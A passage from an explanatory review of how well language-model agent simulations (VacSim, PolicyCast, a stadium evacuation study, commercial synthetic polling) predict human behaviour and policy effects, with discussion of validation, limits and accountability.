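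All these models were base models answering multiple-choice questions one at a time. The evidence is less favourable for aligned models, which most policy simulations use. The loss from alignment has grown in newer generations of Qwen. In SP-ABCBench, the privacy and security tests, Li and colleagues found that smaller models often did better than larger ones, and GPT-4.1 Nano, the smallest of its family, scored highest on attitudes. In the customer-service test, Zhou and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4 were among the weakest at behaving like real customers.

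*Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) tested whether models can continue long records of individual people's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 44.55, while most models scored between 32 and 41. Human annotators who saw the same records did substantially better. Newer models may have narrowed this gap, since general progress should help with finding the relevant evidence in a long record, which is part of the task.

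Knowledge seems to help a model less in simulating an interaction than in predicting effects, judging by the gap between predicting and simulating effects in REFLEX. A stronger model may therefore get better at forecasting without getting better at standing in for Rosa.

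## How have simulations built for policy fared, and which uses are defended?

The example of Rosa follows the weekly routine of VacSim, which Hou and colleagues built to study whether agents could help governments choose vaccine policies. They compared VacSim with survey data and expert opinion, and reported both its failures and its successes. They present it as early research, not guidance on vaccination.

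### How VacSim works

VacSim has 100 agents, whose characteristics come from a US survey with 13 million responses between January 2021 and February 2022. Each simulated week, an agent reads three news articles and three messages from other agents. When asked whether it would accept a vaccine today, it can answer "definitely not", "probably not", "probably" or "definitely". The first two count as hesitant.

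The researchers tested payments, community ambassadors and mandates, each in a weak and a strong version. A weak payment might be $10 and a strong one $50. Agents' attitudes changed sharply as soon as the simulation started, so each run had five weeks without a policy before 15 weeks with one. The result of a run is the average hesitancy over its last three weeks, and the researchers repeated each run with five random seeds.

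In early tests, models with safety training tended to favour vaccination, and pro-vaccine sources convinced them easily. Hou and colleagues therefore wrote long prompts that told agents to be stubborn when necessary, and added an explanation of why people hesitate.

### Adjusting the level of hesitancy

The prompts were not enough, so the researchers also adjusted the agents' answers with a method they call attitude modulation. Each agent states a probability for every answer, and the program changes these probabilities before drawing one:

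new Pᵢ = Pᵢ^(1/T) ÷ Σ Pₖ^(1/T)

Pᵢ is the agent's probability for answer i, the sum runs over all four answers, and T is the temperature. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower values make the agent's most likely answer even more likely, and higher values even out the probabilities. The ranking of the answers stays the same. For each model, the researchers tried six temperatures from 0.1 to 2 and kept the one that brought hesitancy after five weeks closest to the real starting level of 45%.

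Adjusting the temperature to correct the starting level can also change the policy's simulated effect. Suppose an agent gives the four answers probabilities of 10, 10, 35 and 45%, and a payment changes these to 5, 5, 35 and 55%.

| Temperature | Hesitancy without payment | Hesitancy with payment | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 1% | 5 points |
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
| 2 | 33% | 25% | 8 points |

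The payment's effect on this agent ranges from 5 to 10 points, and a survey of hesitancy before the payment cannot show which figure is right.

Agents could also come close to the survey's 45% by answering almost at random. As the temperature rises, each of the four answers approaches a probability of 25%, so hesitancy, which covers two of them, approaches 50%. Hou and colleagues suspect that high temperatures explain why some models' answers fitted their personas poorly.

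At the best temperature, Llama 3.1, Phi and Qwen 2.5 had an average error of 0.6 points. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2 stayed more than 20 points from the real level, possibly because their training had biased them towards accepting vaccines. None of the models was a base model.

### Do VacSim's positive results hold up?

A strong policy should reduce hesitancy more than a weak one. Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and two versions of Llama 3 passed this test, with a difference of at least two percentage points. Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Phi got the effect of some stronger policies wrong, and the researchers dropped them. Phi failed even though it had matched the starting level of hesitancy almost perfectly.

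Two points is a low threshold because, even with 100 agents, three weeks and five seeds, random sampling of answers could give the difference between two policies a standard error of nearly two points. All the models responded in the right direction when the researchers replaced pro-vaccine news with anti-vaccine news, but this is a much bigger change than raising a payment from $10 to $50.

Hou and colleagues then ran Llama 3.1 for 35 weeks and compared its hesitancy with the survey's. The closest curve was off by an average of 2.82 percentage points, but the researchers had already tuned the model to start at the right level. This curve was also the best of several, each simulating a single different policy, whereas Americans experienced a mixture, as the researchers acknowledge. The survey cannot show what hesitancy would have been without those policies, so even a perfect match would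 not confirm the effect of any of them.

The simulation's ranking of the six policies came close to that of 18 university researchers in public health and related fields. With Llama 3.1, it matched the experts' combined ranking on 13 of the 15 possible pairs of policies. This gives a Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between rankings, of (13 − 2) ÷ 15 = 0.733. Random rankings would agree or disagree at least this strongly 5.6% of the time. Hou and colleagues call the result significant, but it narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold. They also tested four models, which made a chance match more likely. All four had already passed the test of strong against weak policies. If the experts also preferred the strong versions, that alone would make three of the 15 pairs match.

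The experts' ranking is also an uncertain standard. The experts considered how feasible and acceptable each policy was as well as its likely results, while the simulation's ranking depended only on hesitancy.

Removing a model's refusals did not help. The modified Llama 3 had a τ of 0.276, compared with 0.333 for the ordinary one, and neither figure differs reliably from zero.

Some individual agents behaved oddly. One woman's probability of hesitancy moved between 96% and 50% from week 14 to week 17, as her agent weighed a $10 payment and rising hospital admissions against safety concerns. Real people waver too, but a researcher would need to follow them over the same weeks to know whether they waver this much.

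These models date from 2024, and most were small, so newer ones may do better.

### PolicyCast: testing predictions against dated records

Some simulations use agents to represent organisations that a policy affects. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) introduced PolicyCast, which draws on 1,260 AI policies and 711 expert analyses. Models receive evidence from before a decision and predict whether the policy will pass, whom it will affect, and whether it will benefit or harm them. The researchers compare the predictions with official records, researched cases and experts' assessments, and keep these sources separate because some are more certain than others.

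Keeping later information out proved difficult. For 50 policies, the researchers checked whether quotations in the cited sources supported the events said to precede each decision. The quotations supported 289 of 320 events (90%), but 229 of the events the researchers kept came from analyses published after the date of the bill. Such an analysis can describe an earlier event accurately and still reflect hindsight, because its author may know which events turned out to matter.

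Le and colleagues compared methods of predicting which of 99 bills passed. They scored each method by averaging the percentage of adopted bills and the percentage of failed bills that it classified correctly. A rule based only on whether a bill was a US federal one scored 86%, while a language model scored 80% when it read the bill and 89% when it also received earlier events. A multi-agent version scored 96%, but 64% of the bills predated its models' training, so the results may have been in the training data.

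Splitting the task among agents made other predictions worse. The researchers asked three models how 153 policies would affect 34 types of organisation, such as chipmakers and AI laboratories. One version used a single prompt to cover every organisation, and another used a separate agent for each. The single prompt did better with all three models, both at identifying who would be affected and at distinguishing benefit from harm. Letting the agents read each other's answers and revise their own made almost no difference. However, the models were old ones such as GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3, and a language model had extracted the correct answers from experts' analyses.

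The agents' conversations were also misleading about persuasion. In 121 cases where an agent had accepted another's proposal, Le and colleagues returned the agent to its earlier state and varied what it read.

| What the agent read | Took the proposed action |
|---|---|
| No proposal | 5.8% |
| The full proposal, with arguments | 35.5% |
| Only that the action was an option | 40.5% |

The difference between the last two rows could be chance, but the arguments clearly added little. In a policy simulation, if only the run with a heat-pump subsidy mentions heat pumps, agents may buy them because of the reminder rather than the subsidy. A fairer comparison would mention heat pumps in both runs. Real people respond to reminders too, but not necessarily as strongly.

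PolicyCast's agents also invented a partnership between NVIDIA and Microsoft. In a simulation of the 2024 pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a US federal programme that gives researchers computing power, each company's agent independently proposed working with the other to supply the computing power. According to the records, both companies took part, but each made its own commitment to the government programme, $30 million from NVIDIA and $20 million from Microsoft, as did four other firms.

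Someone who trusted this result might regulate an alliance that does not exist. The two agents' agreement made the result look more credible, but both ran on the same model. Instructions also strongly influenced alliances. In a simulation of US export controls on semiconductors, none of 77 proposed coalitions linked American and Chinese organisations. When the prompt asked agents to include a partner from the other side, 37 of 72 coalitions did.

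### An evacuation simulation that changed procedures

*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes the clearest case of a simulation influencing practice. The researchers worked with five members of a university's emergency-preparedness team for 16 months and rebuilt the simulation in response to their criticism.

Li and colleagues first simulated 100 students discussing a lockdown online. The team cared about misinformation but saw no way to check the result, partly because students talk on private channels. Li and colleagues therefore switched to simulating an evacuation of the stadium during the annual graduation ceremony, which everyone could observe.

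Mistakes in the next versions turned out to be useful. When all the agents moved at the same speed, a team member asked about people with disabilities. Others pointed out that students would look for their families and meet them at landmarks, which nobody had mentioned when the researchers first asked what the simulation needed. At the real ceremony in May 2025, more than half of the people present were family or friends, and the worst congestion was near their seats.

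The final version had about 13,000 agents representing students, families and coordinators. GPT-4.1 handled their decisions and messages, while fixed rules controlled their movement through a model of the stadium. The team judged that the simulation reproduced a normal exit, which takes about 20 minutes, and then used it to explore severe weather and bomb threats.

Moving the coordinators hardly changed the simulated evacuation time. In severe weather, opening an unused exit in the northwest corner cut the time to evacuate 80% of the agents by 23%. It also helped in a bomb threat, unless the bomb was near that exit.

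The team made several changes:

- It showed recordings of an earlier version to coordinators when training them for the 2025 ceremony.
- It revised the guidance on directing both nearby and distant groups during a threat in one part of the stadium.
- It introduced different evacuation procedures for different types of emergency.
- It began a formal review of whether the northwest exit could be opened.

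None of this shows that an evacuation would now be safer, and Li and colleagues did not test that. They checked the simulation only under normal conditions, but people may behave very differently when they fear a bomb. The benefit of the exit may also depend mostly on the stadium's layout. If so, a traditional crowd model could have found it with fewer resources. The researchers leave the comparison with such a model to future work.

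The simulation was still useful to the team for thinking through a plan. Before, they had usually discussed emergencies around a map, and one member said that everyone in those discussions implicitly behaved the same way. A simulation can lead a team to ask a useful question about wheelchair users even if its evacuation times are wrong.

### Who uses simulated publics?

Commercial use has grown faster than public evidence of accuracy. *It's kind of like magic* (Key, 2026) describes a March 2026 Axios article that reported how many people trust their doctors and nurses. The figure came from people simulated by Aaru, a New York company, which the article did not initially disclose. Aaru also advertises that its technology helps select political candidates. Another company, Prime Radiant, is developing simulated voters to advise canvassers in a British mayoral election.

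Established pollsters are also interested in simulated responses. In 2024, YouGov bought Yabble, which produces them, and Savanta now offers clients virtual personas and focus groups. Gallup is testing a method from Simile, a company founded by Stanford researchers who worked on the interview-based agents. Marlar and Ritter report in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses* that about 1,000 members of Gallup's US panel have given in-depth interviews for the project. Gallup will not use simulated answers in its published estimates of public opinion.

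Marlar and Ritter report that early results were close enough to people's answers to justify more research, especially on topics the interviews had covered. They give no error figures but promise to publish detailed results. Gallup also plans to measure how accuracy declines as questions move further from the interview topics and as the agents become out of date. Both matter for policy, since a new proposal is likely to raise questions that nobody asked in the interviews.

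Government use is harder to document. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) says governments are increasingly turning to simulated opinion but names none. The most specific example comes from Key, who cites a 2025 report in The Spectator that Morgan McSweeney, then the British prime minister's chief of staff, was experimenting with synthetic voters. Key does not report that the experiments influenced any policy. Jon Nash, a co-founder of Prime Radiant, told Key that there was "very little appetite for anything synthetic" in policy work because it lacked credibility.

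Simulations are attractive partly because they can test a proposal in secret. Governments often leak proposals to see how people react, then appear to make a U-turn when they drop one. Artificial Societies, a company that sells networks of simulated people, offers to test confidential positions on simulated regulators, civil servants and legislators' staff. But simulations are hardest to check when they represent the people who are hardest to recruit for a survey.

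In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a study for the Pew Research Center, Smith (2026) found that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look almost universal. A health ministry that relied on them might pay for separate campaigns for groups that barely differ, or skip a campaign because nearly everyone already seems to agree.

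Simulated surveys can be checked against election results. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compares them with polling averages from the same day in 14 races. The typical error in the margin between the two parties was 8.3 percentage points for simulated surveys and 6.4 for polling averages. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result, and 14 races is a small sample. However, the forecasts were made before the election, so the models could not have memorised the outcome.

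Combining simulated and human answers has more support. Manoel Horta Ribeiro, a computer scientist at Princeton, told Key that this was "kind of like magic". But the measured gains in precision from language models have so far been only a few per cent.

There is also no agreed standard for how accurate a simulated public should be. eWEEK describes a test that the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, is developing. In the test, a model predicts the full range of a group's answers, and the prediction is compared with the group's real answers. This can identify which groups a model represents badly, but it cannot determine how large an error a government should accept.

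### Exploration, training and forecasts

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* that five challenges facing these simulations, including bias, a lack of diversity and excessive agreement with users, are tractable. They consider simulations already suitable for pilot and exploratory studies. Training on human data has since made answers more realistic, which supports part of their case, but no one has tested whether it also makes the simulated effects of policies on interacting agents more realistic.

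Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, think better agents would not be enough. Policies often work by changing what people see, what they are allowed to do or what it costs them. For example, a social network might slow the spread of a rumour by ranking it lower in people's feeds. A simulation in which agents simply exchange messages has no feed to change, so the researcher might instead tell the agents that the rumour is less visible. The result would then depend on how the model interprets that statement. This objection applies less to VacSim, which ranks news and messages, or to the stadium simulation, which has a realistic layout.

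Taillandier and colleagues draw the line according to what people use the simulation for:

| Use | Their position |
|---|---|
| Games, training and role-play | Valuable, with safeguards against false information |
| Exploring possible explanations | Defensible if the results meet minimum standards |
| Testing explanations | Only with hybrid models, checked against data at several levels |
| Precise forecasts, including of policy effects | Not supported by current methods |

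They leave open whether the last limit is permanent. They also consider it relatively safe to use a language model to describe the results of a traditional simulation, since the model has no influence on the numbers. The model could still invent a cause for the results.

Exploratory results have to meet four standards. A pattern should persist across random seeds and temperatures, survive changes in wording, appear in different model families, and lead to a prediction that researchers can test on people. VacSim would have trouble meeting the standard on model families, because some models got the effect of stronger policies wrong. That standard may be too strict, since one weak model's failure is little evidence against a better model. But dropping the models that fail, as Hou and colleagues did, makes agreement among the rest less informative.

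It can also be hard to keep exploration separate from forecasting. A ministry that funds the top-ranked of six vaccine policies is relying on a forecast, even if ranking them sounds exploratory. The evacuation study was meant to support discussion rather than prediction, but it produced a figure of 23% for a new exit. A team could reasonably use that figure as a reason to inspect the exit, but not as the expected benefit in a budget.

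Li, Das and Shirado argue that simulations become useful through repeated work with the people who will act on the results. They recommend starting with a routine event that everyone can check and building up to rarer ones. They think the method suits decisions the team can change, such as staffing for transport disruptions or beds for predictable peaks in hospital demand. They consider it less suited to online misinformation and long-term climate policy, because there is often no stable baseline and no single team controls the response.

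Their approach lets officials spot missing details, but it can also make them overconfident. A team that has spent a year improving a simulation may be reluctant to doubt it, and the researchers warn that users may overlook errors and demographic biases as their trust grows.

### Participation and accountability

*We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) argues that accuracy is not enough, because an accurate simulation can do more harm in the wrong hands. A model of a crowd could help a university plan an evacuation or help an attacker cause the most damage. A model of immigrants' behaviour could improve public services or make deportations more effective.

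One proposal sets three conditions: officials should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical evidence, nobody should simulate a population without its participation, and someone must be accountable for the result.

Luo and colleagues want the people affected to help choose the scenarios, the outcomes and the assumptions about behaviour, and to be able to contest the interpretation. The evacuation study only partly met this standard for participation. It involved the officials who would use the simulation, but its core participants did not include the students and families whom the agents represented. Those families might have pointed out much earlier that they would look for each other.

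Luo and colleagues would also count any conflict between a simulation and a community's own account as a failure of the simulation. This goes too far, because people can be wrong about what influences them. Luo and colleagues are more persuasive when they argue that historical data may be a poor standard for judging simulations. If a benefits office has long turned away disabled applicants, a simulation that matches its records may treat low demand as a sign that disabled people prefer not to apply. A field trial with an accessible application process could provide better evidence than either the records or the simulation.

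Accountability requires a record of who commissioned the simulation, who chose the scenarios and who checked the results. Luo and colleagues want the checking to be independent of whoever commissioned the work, and they want people harmed by a decision to be able to challenge it. They also call for public reports, updated with each new use, that explain how developers validated a simulation and where it has failed. They criticise commercial platforms for using proprietary agents and giving little support for measuring uncertainty.

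These conditions would make simulations slower, more expensive, and so less appealing. Full consultation may be excessive for deciding where to place stadium volunteers, but it is much easier to justify when a simulation could affect who receives a benefit. Luo and colleagues warn that even a tentative result can gain authority once it enters an official record, because later analysts may treat it as an established baseline and calibrate their own models to it.
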